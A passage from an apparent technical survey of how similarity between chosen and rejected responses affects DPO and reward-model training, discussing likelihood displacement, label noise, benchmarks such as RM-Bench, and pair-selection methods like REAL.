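| (1.5, 0.2) | (1, 0) | 1.5 | +0.79 | +0.50 | +0.29 |

The chosen response becomes more probable only if g₊·g₋ is smaller than |g₊|², and the rejected response becomes less probable only if g₊·g₋ is smaller than |g₋|². When g₊ = (1, 0) and g₋ = (1.5, 0.2), g₊·g₋ is 1.5 and |g₊|² is 1, so both responses become less probable, which is called likelihood displacement. Swapping the labels makes both more probable, which is a problem if the rejected response is unsafe.

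The condition for the chosen response to gain probability can also be written as |g₋| cos θ < |g₊|, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is 0.5, the chosen response loses probability only when the rejected gradient is more than twice as long as the chosen one. If the cosine is 0.99, a rejected gradient just over 1% longer is enough. Gradients with similar directions therefore make displacement easy, but they aren't sufficient, since two gradients of equal length can never lower the chosen response's probability in this approximation. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the probabilities of both responses tended to fall.

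Nearly identical gradients produce a smaller update, but its side effects can be larger relative to the margin it gains. With g₊ = (1, 0) and g₋ = (1.1, 0.02), one step lowers the chosen log-probability by 0.1 and widens the margin by only 0.0104. If the gradients stayed the same, widening the margin by 1 would lower the chosen log-probability by 9.6, compared with 1.7 in the example with g₋ = (1.5, 0.2). DPO keeps updating on a pair until its margin is wide, so many small steps on a close pair can add up to a large drop in the chosen log-probability.

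One possible remedy is to give the chosen response more weight than the rejected one. In the (1.5, 0.2) example, the chosen response gains probability if its weight is more than 1.5 times the rejected response's. Above about 1.53 times, the rejected response also gains probability. The range between these ratios narrows as the gradients align more closely. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a ratio of 1.51 here and always falls within the range.

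The dot product g₊·g₋ is a sum over the rejected tokens, so it can also be used to see how much each token contributes. Dutulescu and colleagues give the example of a rejected solution to a maths problem that contains some correct arithmetic. If a token's gradient points the same way as the chosen response's gradient, lowering that token's probability tends to lower the chosen response's probability too. Their method, one of several that weight tokens separately, weakens the penalty on such tokens.

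### Where the difference falls

The position of the difference also matters. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs that differed in a single word and varying the shared text that followed it. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more probable. When both ended in "sentiment", the chosen response's probability fell, and it fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those of words shared by both responses were closely aligned, with cosine similarity near 1 for some.

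A simplified model shows why the shared words after the difference might lower the chosen response's probability. Suppose a shared word has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one. Its logit gradient is one minus its probability, which gives 0.1 in the chosen response and 0.3 in the rejected one. Training pushes the word up by 0.1 and down by 0.3, so if both contexts share the same logits, the word loses probability in both responses. Each shared word then subtracts a little from the chosen response's total. This requires the shared words to be more predictable after the chosen word than after the rejected one, which Yuan and colleagues assume but which won't hold for every pair.

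The GPT-2 results fit this account better than they fit the exact condition. According to the condition, the chosen response's probability should have risen even with the shared endings, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The condition therefore helps explain how displacement can happen, but it doesn't reliably predict whether it will.

The gradients from a shared opening cancel, but the opening can still make the chosen response less probable. Training on the Canberra and Sydney sentences directly targets only the last word, but the update changes parameters that also produce "The capital of Australia is". The opening's log-probability may therefore shift, by the same amount in both responses. If it drops by more than "Canberra" gains, the whole chosen sentence becomes less probable. Yuan and colleagues expect this to be more likely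 with a longer opening.

When the responses are single words, Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen one gains probability, but their proof assumes that training changes only the model's last layer. Razin and colleagues allow the model's internal representations to change as well, and find displacement even with one-word responses. Their analysis, which leads to the CHES score, also simplifies training by treating those representations as free parameters and the training steps as infinitely small. They also show that other pairs in the dataset can add to the displacement, even when their responses are quite different, so calculations for a single pair may understate it.

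### The size of an update and the part that is wanted

Neither the similarity of a pair nor the size of its update shows how much of the update is useful. In the two-feature example, suppose the first feature measures length and the second measures correctness. All of the close pair's small update then goes to correctness. The distant pair's update mostly rewards length, and its smaller component lowers the weight on correctness. Now suppose, with the same numbers, that the first feature measures helpfulness and the second measures a trivial punctuation habit. The close pair then contributes nothing useful, while the distant pair at least rewards helpfulness.

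Small updates can add up if they point in the same direction. At the starting weights, 1,000 close pairs that each add 0.01 to the weight on correctness add 10 in total. If 1,000 distant pairs each change the weight on length by 0.3, upwards or downwards at random, most of the changes cancel out. The total is then typically about 9.5 in either direction, even though each change is 30 times as large. But if the chosen response is always the longer one, nothing cancels and the total is 300. Irrelevant differences therefore do the most harm when they consistently correlate with the label.

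Label noise reduces what close pairs can contribute. If 30% of the 1,000 close pairs have reversed labels, their total drops from 10 to 4, and if the labels are coin flips, it will typically be around 0.3 in either direction. Xie and colleagues make a similar distinction between close pairs that are uninformative near-duplicates and close pairs with a small but decisive difference. One example of the second kind is a pair of programs for finding the largest prime factor of n, which differ by a single letter. The correct program tests whether each candidate j is prime, while the flawed one tests n itself every time. The Bradley–Terry loss gives both kinds of close pair weak updates. Xie and colleagues analyse only the size of updates and leave their direction to future work, so their results don't show what share of an update is wanted.

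The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how much a gradient's size matters. Adam, which is widely used to train language models, divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so multiplying every gradient by 100 would barely change its steps. If Adam trained the two-feature model on the close pair alone, its first step would change the second weight by the full learning rate, as it would for the distant pair.

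The relative size of the pairs' updates still matters when they share a batch, because each training step averages over the examples in the batch. The two example updates average (0.15, −0.07), so Adam would lower the second weight, although the close pair alone would raise it. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the batch's overall gradient, doesn't fix this because it shrinks every pair's contribution by the same factor. Xie and colleagues trained their reward models with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale each parameter's gradient as Adam does, so distance may have a different effect in models trained with Adam. On a dataset made up entirely of close pairs, Adam would take steps of ordinary size, even if the labels were random.

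## What similar pairs do to a reward model

Similar pairs give a reward model small updates, so replacing them with dissimilar pairs might produce a better model from the same amount of data. Shen and colleagues tested this and found that the result depended on the size of the model.

### Dissimilar pairs against random pairs

Shen and colleagues called a pair "high information" if the cosine similarity of its two responses was below 0.8. They trained some reward models only on these pairs and others on random samples of the same size. They compared the models' accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, was often more accurate after training on high-information pairs. For models with 1 billion parameters or more, accuracy differed little between the two kinds of training data.

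Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. The embedding model that measured similarity has at most 33 million parameters, so its similarity scores may be too crude to be relevant to a model with billions. Alternatively, different models may learn different amounts from the same pair. The two explanations are compatible. A small embedding model will probably place the Canberra and Sydney sentences close together, while a large language model that has learned Australia's capital may represent them quite differently. The pair would then score as similar but still produce a sizeable update to the large model.

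A simpler reason may be that the models had already learned most of what they could from the data, so a better choice of pairs couldn't add much. In the same experiments, the larger models gained less from each doubling of the training data, and some models needed only 10% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of the accuracy they got from all of it.

The comparison was also mild, because the random sample included dissimilar pairs too. If 70% of the dataset fell below the 0.8 cutoff, about 70% of the random sample would be "high information". Training on only the similar pairs, or adding a second cutoff, would have sharpened the contrast. It is also possible that dissimilar pairs helped the small model because they had cleaner labels or larger quality gaps, rather than because they were dissimilar.

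The base models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones may behave differently. Overall accuracy could also stay the same while a model trained on dissimilar pairs gets better on dissimilar test pairs and worse on similar ones.

### Training with reversed labels

Shen and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the pairs swapped.

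| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, ten models that used only the text each ranked between 60% and 72% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly. If Llama 2 7B started at 70%, keeping 78.9% of that accuracy would leave it at 55%, a loss of three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

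Still, most of the models held up well, and the reason is that reversing 30% of the labels leaves the majority pointing the right way. Suppose raters prefer the better response with probability q, and a fraction p of the labels is then reversed at random. The better response now carries the "chosen" label with probability

q′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2p)(q − 0.5).

With p = 0.3, each preference's distance from 0.5 shrinks to 40% of what it was. A preference of 0.9 becomes 0.66, and a preference of 0.6 becomes 0.54. Each still favours the same response as before, so a model with unlimited data would rank every pair the same way. The weaker preference is much harder to detect with limited data, because telling 0.54 from 0.5 takes about six times as many pairs as telling 0.6 from 0.5.

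This loss shows up in the predicted probabilities before it affects accuracy, which falls only when the model scores a rejected response above the chosen one. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the probabilities moved towards 0.5, but accuracy held up until they had reversed 30–40% of the labels.

The weaker scores matter for reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the reward as well as the ranking. In the example, the score difference for the strong preference falls from 2.20 to 0.66, and the difference for the weak preference from 0.41 to 0.16. A developer could partly compensate by lowering β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. But the first difference has shrunk to 30% of its original size and the second to 40%, so no single β restores both.

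A reward model is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Shen and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping predictions of similar confidence and averaging the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency across the groups. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, this error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they reversed 30% of the labels.

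The model trained with noise had learned less, even though its calibration error was lower. The original model was overconfident, and the noise made its predictions less confident. Shen and colleagues count each test pair twice, once in each order, so a model that always predicts 0.5 has a calibration error of zero even though it doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones. Calibration is therefore informative only alongside accuracy and the spread of the predicted probabilities.

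HH-RLHF suffered the largest losses with three of the four base models, and it also has the most similar pairs. It's tempting to connect the two, but the connection is a conjecture. LMSYS also has more similar pairs than dissimilar ones, and it kept at least 92% of its accuracy. Llama 2 7B and its Chat version trained on the same HH-RLHF pairs and kept 79% and 93%, so the base model matters a great deal. (The Chat version had already been through preference training on part of HH-RLHF.)

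Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. If 20% of them were already wrong, reversing 30% of all labels at random would shrink the preferences to 24% of their true size, compared with 40% if every label had been correct. Reversing labels separately among the similar and dissimilar pairs of a single dataset would help settle the question.

### Tests with subtle errors

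Accuracy also counts a correct ranking as a full success, however small the margin. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48, while the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement" scored 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference gives a 50.2% probability of preferring the correct sentence. With an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, the wrong sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

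The RM-Bench benchmark is built around such errors. For its chat questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual mistakes into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For maths and programming, they sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept a correct one and an incorrect one. The maths and programming pairs may differ a lot in wording, so the benchmark tests how well reward models detect subtle errors more than how well they compare similar texts. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting.

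When both answers had the same style, the top 20 reward models of 2024 ranked between 65% and 75% of the pairs correctly. The best model overall scored 74.7% on these pairs but only 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, which is worse than guessing.

Newer models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports RM-Bench accuracy for reward models of four sizes, all built on Qwen3.

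| Parameters | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 billion | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

Model size makes almost no difference to accuracy when style and correctness favor the same response, but larger models score 15 percentage points higher when the two conflict. Perhaps larger models can use subtle differences in content that smaller ones miss, which would also help explain why only the smallest model in Shen and colleagues' experiment benefited from dissimilar pairs. The evidence is indirect, though, because RM-Bench varies the test pairs and not the training pairs.

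A reward model can also pick the right response for a bad reason. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) studies reward models that write out an evaluation before choosing. The paper's model lists the differences between the two responses, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria and then judges both responses. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.

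They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on example evaluations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, rose from 84.2% to 85.4%. But the rate of correct verdicts whose stated reasons didn't match the reference evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%, and RM-Bench accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. When the reward also depended on matching the evidence, that rate dropped to 5.1%, and accuracy reached 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. A larger language model wrote the reference evidence, so having the right reasons here means agreeing with that model.

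Chen and colleagues call their results state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had averaged 82.6% on RM-Bench the year before. Listing differences explicitly is evidently not the only way to make a reward model attend to them.

Benchmark designers can also check whether style reveals which response is preferred. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether responses meet an individual user's requirements, trains classifiers on style features alone and paraphrases the responses. It reports that the reward models' preferences persist after paraphrasing.

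### Training on the beginning of each response

A reward model may be affected as much by where two responses differ as by how much they differ. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the end of each chosen and rejected response and trained reward models on what was left, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives overall RewardBench accuracy by the share of each response kept.

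| Training data | All | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork preferences | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow preferences | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Discarding half of the text did little harm overall. Qi and colleagues included the Stanford data because people wrote its responses. The effect appears there too, so it isn't just a product of how language models generate text from left to right.

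They also trained separate models on UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. The models' average accuracy on UltraFeedback was 88% with either full responses or half of each response, and 71% with a tenth.

Accuracy changed much more in some RewardBench categories than in the total. With the Skywork data, keeping 40% of each response raised accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 81% but lowered it on chat from 81% to 70%. With the RLHFlow data, removing half the text raised reasoning accuracy from 60% to 84%. This gain accounts for the whole improvement in the total, since accuracy on chat and safety fell slightly. Its size suggests that something in the full responses had misled the model.

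Length may explain part of the result. If each response loses the same share of its tokens, the longer response is still longer after the cut, so a reward model that relies on length would lose very little accuracy. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens would remove the length cue.

Whole-response similarity scores don't show where the responses differ. Two pairs of 100-word responses can both have an edit distance of 20 words, even if one pair differs only in the first 20 words and the other only in the last 20. If each response is cut to its first half, the first pair keeps its entire difference, but the second becomes two identical texts, from which a reward model learns nothing. The same cut would reduce both the Canberra and Sydney sentences to "The capital of".

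The truncation results therefore show only that these datasets and this benchmark rarely depend on how responses end, not that endings are unimportant. They also suggest reporting similarity separately for the beginning and the end of responses, because two long answers with different openings and similar endings may teach a reward model more than their overall similarity score implies.

### Similarity to the prompt

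*Preference learning in shades of gray* reports cosine similarities for HH-RLHF between each response and its prompt, not between the two responses. These peak at about 0.75 to 0.85, which shows that most responses stay on topic. But two responses that each have a similarity of 0.8 with the prompt can have a similarity with each other anywhere from 0.28, when their vectors lie on opposite sides of the prompt's, to 1, when their vectors point in the same direction.

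A response's similarity to the prompt can still help a reward model. Adding it as an extra input raised accuracy from 72% to 77%, and also adding length, toxicity and signs of refusal raised accuracy to 83%. Prompt similarity should help least with near-duplicate pairs, because it is almost the same for both responses and so barely changes the difference between their scores.

### Telling the model how strong a preference is

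An ordinary label records only which response was preferred. The Canberra pair and the brainstorming pair get the same kind of label, although one has a decisive difference and the other is close to a tie. To add information about strength, developers can subtract a margin m inside the loss, which becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), and use a larger m for stronger preferences. They can also replace the label with the share of raters who agreed. If three out of four raters agreed, the loss is lowest at a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1, and rises if the difference grows further.

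These methods need to measure preference strength on a common numerical scale, which is hard to do. For example, quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences, but some raters are quicker than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the strengths within a group of comparable decisions, such as those of a single rater.

Let s₁ be the score difference for the stronger preference in a group of two and s₂ the difference for the weaker one. ResponseRank adds an artificial item with a fixed value of 0 and trains the model to rank the three in the order s₁, s₂, 0. The probability of that order is

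e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. When the group has only one comparison, the probability reduces to σ(s) = e^s / (e^s + 1), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. Developers can therefore mix pairs that have strength information with pairs that don't.

When both pairs' reward differences start at zero, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes each difference up with a strength of 0.5. ResponseRank pushes the stronger preference with 0.67 and the weaker one with 0.17, which helps a similar pair if its preference is the stronger one. In the two-feature model, the distant pair's first update was 34 times as large as the close pair's. If the close pair had the stronger preference, ResponseRank would reduce that ratio to about 8. The distant pair's update would still be larger because ResponseRank changes the strength of the push but not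 the distance between the responses.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgements for each pair. Using agreement among the four raters as the measure of strength improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. It also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, though measuring agreement takes several judgements per pair. Using raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times didn't help, but the raters also answered other questions about each pair, which may have obscured how long the choice itself took.

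Even random strength rankings improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, so part of the benefit there comes from the ranking loss reducing overfitting. Random rankings didn't help on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point gain there is better evidence that strength information is useful.

Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether a model has learned preference strength, separately from whether it ranks pairs correctly. They correlate the absolute difference in true value between two items with the absolute difference in the model's scores. The exact measure works only in simulations, because the true values in real datasets are unknown. It is also insensitive to scale. If noise halved every score difference, the correlation would stay the same, but the predicted probabilities would move towards 0.5.

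For similar pairs, agreement between raters is more useful in practice than any measure of the text. Four people would probably agree on the Canberra pair and split on the pair with "into" in one response and "to" in the other, even though the wording is nearly identical within both pairs.

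## The case for training on dissimilar pairs

Generating dozens of answers to a prompt costs little, but paying people to compare them is expensive. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) cites an estimate of about $0.67 for each human preference label. Developers therefore have reason to choose carefully which pairs to label, and the argument for choosing dissimilar pairs is that people can rank them more reliably. If raters pick the better response in 60% of similar pairs and 90% of dissimilar ones, then among 1,000 labels of each kind, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 200 for similar pairs and by 800 for dissimilar pairs. Dissimilar pairs also tend to give a reward model larger updates, and developers can measure similarity before collecting any labels.

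In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) turn this argument into a method for selecting pairs. They estimate that 30–40% of pairs in existing human-labelled data are wrong or ambiguous, and they expect similar responses to be the hardest to label correctly.

### How REAL selects a pair

The method starts with several unlabelled responses to one prompt. It passes each response through the base language model without the prompt, takes the last layer's vector for every token (the hidden states), and averages them. For a response y with L tokens, the embedding is

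e(y) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L.

It then calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of responses. The "hard" pair has the highest similarity and the "easy" pair has the lowest. For the "centroid" pair, a clustering algorithm divides the responses into two groups, and the response nearest the centre of each group is chosen. A random pair serves as the baseline. Only the selected pair goes to the raters.

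Zhang and colleagues compared embeddings at six points during DPO training. Embeddings of the prompt and response together changed noticeably, but those of the response alone barely changed, so developers who leave out the prompt can select all the pairs once, before training begins.

Most prompts in the first experiment had only three responses. For these prompts, the centroid method's best division puts the two most similar responses in one group and leaves the third by itself. The two grouped responses are equally far from their centre, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The centroid pair consists of one of them and the third response, so it can be the least similar pair or the pair of intermediate similarity, but never the most similar.

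### Results on Reddit answers

The first experiment used SHP-2, a larger version of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, in which Reddit votes determine the labels. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on chosen responses and then trained each with DPO on the four kinds of pair. The table shows the average margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses in held-out pairs.

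| Model | Centroid | Easy | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.54 | 2.33 | 2.23 | 1.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.65 | 3.28 | 3.18 | 2.85 |

The order is the same for all three models, and easy pairs also beat hard ones with two other loss functions. But easy pairs beat random ones by only 0.04 to 0.10, while hard pairs trail random ones by 0.33 to 0.40. Avoiding the most similar pair seems to matter much more than finding the least similar one.

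Pairs of middling similarity may have been the most useful. With three responses, a random pair is equally likely to be the hard, the middle or the easy one. If the margin from a mixture were the average of the margins from its parts, the middle pairs would have a margin of 3.41 for Llama 2, compared with 3.28 for the easy pairs. The same calculation favours the middle pairs for Phi and Pythia. Margins may not average this way, but an advantage for the middle pairs would help explain why the centroid pairs, which mix the middle and easy ones, did best.

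Label errors may not fully explain why the hard pairs did badly. Zhang and colleagues had already removed pairs in which the chosen answer's vote score was less than 1.5 times the rejected answer's, which should have eliminated many near-ties.

A wide margin also doesn't guarantee better answers. Both the chosen and the rejected responses ended training with lower implicit rewards in the easy pairs than in the hard ones, so the easy pairs' wider margin came from rejected responses losing more probability. When GPT-4 compared the SHP-2 models' answers to 100 prompts with the reference model's, the centroid model had the highest win rate, but the easy model had the highest loss rate.

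### Results on HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has only one pair per prompt, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the pairs by cosine similarity and divided them in half. They trained on the less similar half (easy), the more similar half (hard) or a random half, separately for the helpfulness and harmlessness data. The easy half gave wider test margins and lower test loss than the random half, and the hard half did worse than the random half. The easy and hard halves also contain different prompts, which could affect the results. Zhang and colleagues cite the SHP-2 experiment, where all four kinds of pair came from the same prompts, as evidence that the prompts didn't cause the differences.

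Selecting easy pairs reduces the labelling work by an estimated 28–65%. The estimate comes from comparing how many easy pairs and how many random pairs a model needed to reach the same margin. For 22,000 labels at $0.67 each, this would save roughly $4,100 to $9,600 of the $14,700 cost.

The experiment still used the label of every pair, because Zhang and colleagues made the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the entire training set. They point out that a developer could fine-tune on other data instead, but the 28–65% saving hasn't been shown in that case.

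The saving also matters less if people don't do the labelling. *Alignment Data Map* puts the cost of scoring a sample with GPT-4o at about $0.005, which would be about $110 for 22,000 samples. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* avoids this expense by always labelling the larger model's response as chosen. Models trained on the same pairs relabelled by GPT-4o performed about as well on most benchmarks.

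### Win rates from 100 prompts

GPT-4 also judged the HH-RLHF models against their reference models, using 100 prompts for each comparison. The table gives the share each model won.

| Data and model | Easy | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Phi-1.5 | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| Harmlessness, Pythia 2.8B | 69% | 64% | 65% |
| Harmlessness, Llama 2 7B | 72% | 67% | 66% |
| Helpfulness, Phi-1.5 | 76% | 71% | 72% |
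| Helpfulness, Pythia 2.8B | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Helpfulness, Llama 2 7B | 80% | 76% | 78% |

Zhang and colleagues report a standard error of up to 0.045 and a 90% margin of error of 0.0074. The margin should be 1.645 times the standard error, so the correct figure is 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points, ten times the printed one. The easy models lead the others by 6 points at most, so all of their leads are within the correct margin.

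The easy models won all six comparisons, which is more suggestive than any single gap. Their win rate averaged 70.7%, against 67.2% for random pairs and 66.7% for hard ones. If all 600 judgements for each kind of data were independent, the 3.5-point lead over random would have a 90% margin of error of about 4.4 points. So easy pairs may well be better, but these win rates aren't enough to establish it. There is even less evidence that hard pairs are harmful, because the hard models beat the random ones in three of the six comparisons.

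### Relabelling with GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues tested whether similar pairs have worse labels by having GPT-4 choose the better response in 200 pairs from each easy and hard subset, and in 200 random pairs for comparison. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels most often on the easy pairs and least often on the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hard subset contains more incorrect labels, and that the damage from these errors outweighs whatever a model could learn from the hard pairs.

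The result shows that judges disagree more about similar pairs, but it doesn't show which judge is wrong. If GPT-4 and the original rater each picked the better response 80% of the time, independently, they would disagree on 32% of pairs, although only 20% of the original labels would be wrong. GPT-4 also isn't reliable enough to settle which label is right. In tests for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier model family, GPT-4 matched only 58.6% of the company's own helpfulness labels.

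People disagree with each other about as often. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that a fourth rater matched the verdict of the first three 62.7% of the time when raters could also call the responses equal. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes much of this disagreement to differences in what individual users want. If half of users prefer a short answer and half a detailed one, neither label is a mistake, and discarding the pair hides the division of opinion.

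The models trained on the easy subset may also have won more often partly because they had learned GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 agreed more with the labels in that subset, and it then judged the models. Human judges would help settle this.

Asking the same person twice is a cleaner test of a label's reliability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They picked the same response 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it "much" better, and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The percentages imply groups of only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could be due to chance. It also relates reliability to the strength of the preference, not to similarity of wording.

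### What Llama 3 discarded

Zhang and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 as a precedent for filtering out similar pairs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained both its reward model and its DPO models on pairs in which raters had called the chosen response "significantly better" or "better", and discarded "samples with similar responses". "Similar" almost certainly refers to the ratings rather than the wording, because raters had four options and the two that Meta doesn't mention keeping are "slightly better" and "marginally better".

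*Llama 2* uses "similar" in the same way, giving "negligibly better" as an example. Another clue is that Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on edited responses, which raters made by improving the chosen response, sometimes by hand. Many of these were presumably close in wording to the originals, so a filter on wording would have removed them.

Llama 3 is therefore a precedent for removing pairs with a small quality gap. Meta's earlier results show why a developer might do that. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness and safety reward models, each tested on its own kind of data, grouped by the raters' verdict.

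| Raters' verdict | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The models do little better than guessing on the closest pairs. Meta found that raters also agreed less on these pairs, and it considered accuracy on the more distinct pairs most important for improving the chat model. But low test accuracy on close pairs doesn't mean that training on them is harmful, and the Llama 3 report doesn't compare its filter with training on every pair.

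### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Developers of more recent models also select pairs for quality gaps. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers got worse results after updating an older recipe with a better judge and stronger models to write the responses. They suspect that nearly all the responses had become good, leaving little contrast between chosen and rejected. They then included responses from weaker models in every set of candidates and always used the worst candidate as the rejected response. The new pairs clearly outperformed the old dataset.

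*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt for a Japanese model and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The LLM-jp-4 and Olmo 3 teams also both limited differences in length. The LLM-jp-4 team dropped pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, and the Olmo 3 team capped the difference at 100 tokens for chat data. So both teams wanted responses that differed a lot in quality but not in length, which is different from selecting for low similarity overall.

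The reason a large quality gap helps is less clear. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that selecting for contrast works mainly because it yields better chosen responses, and that the rejected response often matters little. Olmo 3's developers got their improvement by making the rejected responses worse. Both findings could be right if the rejected response matters only when it is nearly as good as the chosen one.

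Existing filters on the text target near-duplicates. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) found pairs with identical responses in a public set of 3,000 reasoning examples. Such pairs contribute nothing to DPO. Removing duplicate questions and every pair whose two final answers matched left 1,659 examples.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and removes pairs with a SequenceMatcher ratio of 0.90 or higher, on the grounds that they carry no meaningful preference signal. This ratio is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. The filter would remove the brainstorming pair, which scores 0.98, and keep the Canberra and Sydney sentences, which score 0.86. But if the same error were the only difference between two 100-word answers, the ratio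 would be about 0.99 and the filter would discard the pair even though the preference is clear.

### Whether clear pairs teach enough

However, pairs that are easy to label may teach a model only what it already knows. Most fine-tuned models can probably already tell that "OK." is a better response than "Sure, I can do that" when the user has asked for "OK". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that similar examples can help a model learn a more precise boundary between good and bad responses, and they present their experiments as a test of whether this benefit outweighs the extra labelling errors. Revised pairs, whose responses are deliberately similar, offer this benefit with less risk of error because the editor knows what changed.

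*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to REAL, finding that a limited labelling budget is better spent on pairs with small predicted reward margins. However, its labels came from an automated stand-in for human raters, and it didn't account for close pairs being harder for people to judge. The two results are compatible if close pairs are valuable when their labels are reliable and harmful when they aren't. Pang and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that small-margin pairs are more likely to be mislabelled, but keep them and train on them differently.

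Pairs with a very clear preference don't seem to offer much advantage in newer models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) ran DPO on fresh responses from the model in training and compared random pairs with a method that picks the prompts where the model is least certain and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margins. The selected pairs gave no meaningful improvement in win rate, and each round took about 20 times as long. They helped prevent Gemma 2B from losing general ability in some runs, but the effect was much smaller in stronger models.

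These two studies select pairs by reward margin. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, test similarity more directly. They sample up to 128 responses per prompt and select the two that maximize

s(y₁) + s(y₂) − λ cos(y₁, y₂),

where s(y) is roughly a response's average similarity to all the other samples. The first two terms favour typical responses, which tend to be good ones, and the last term penalizes similarity between the two. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

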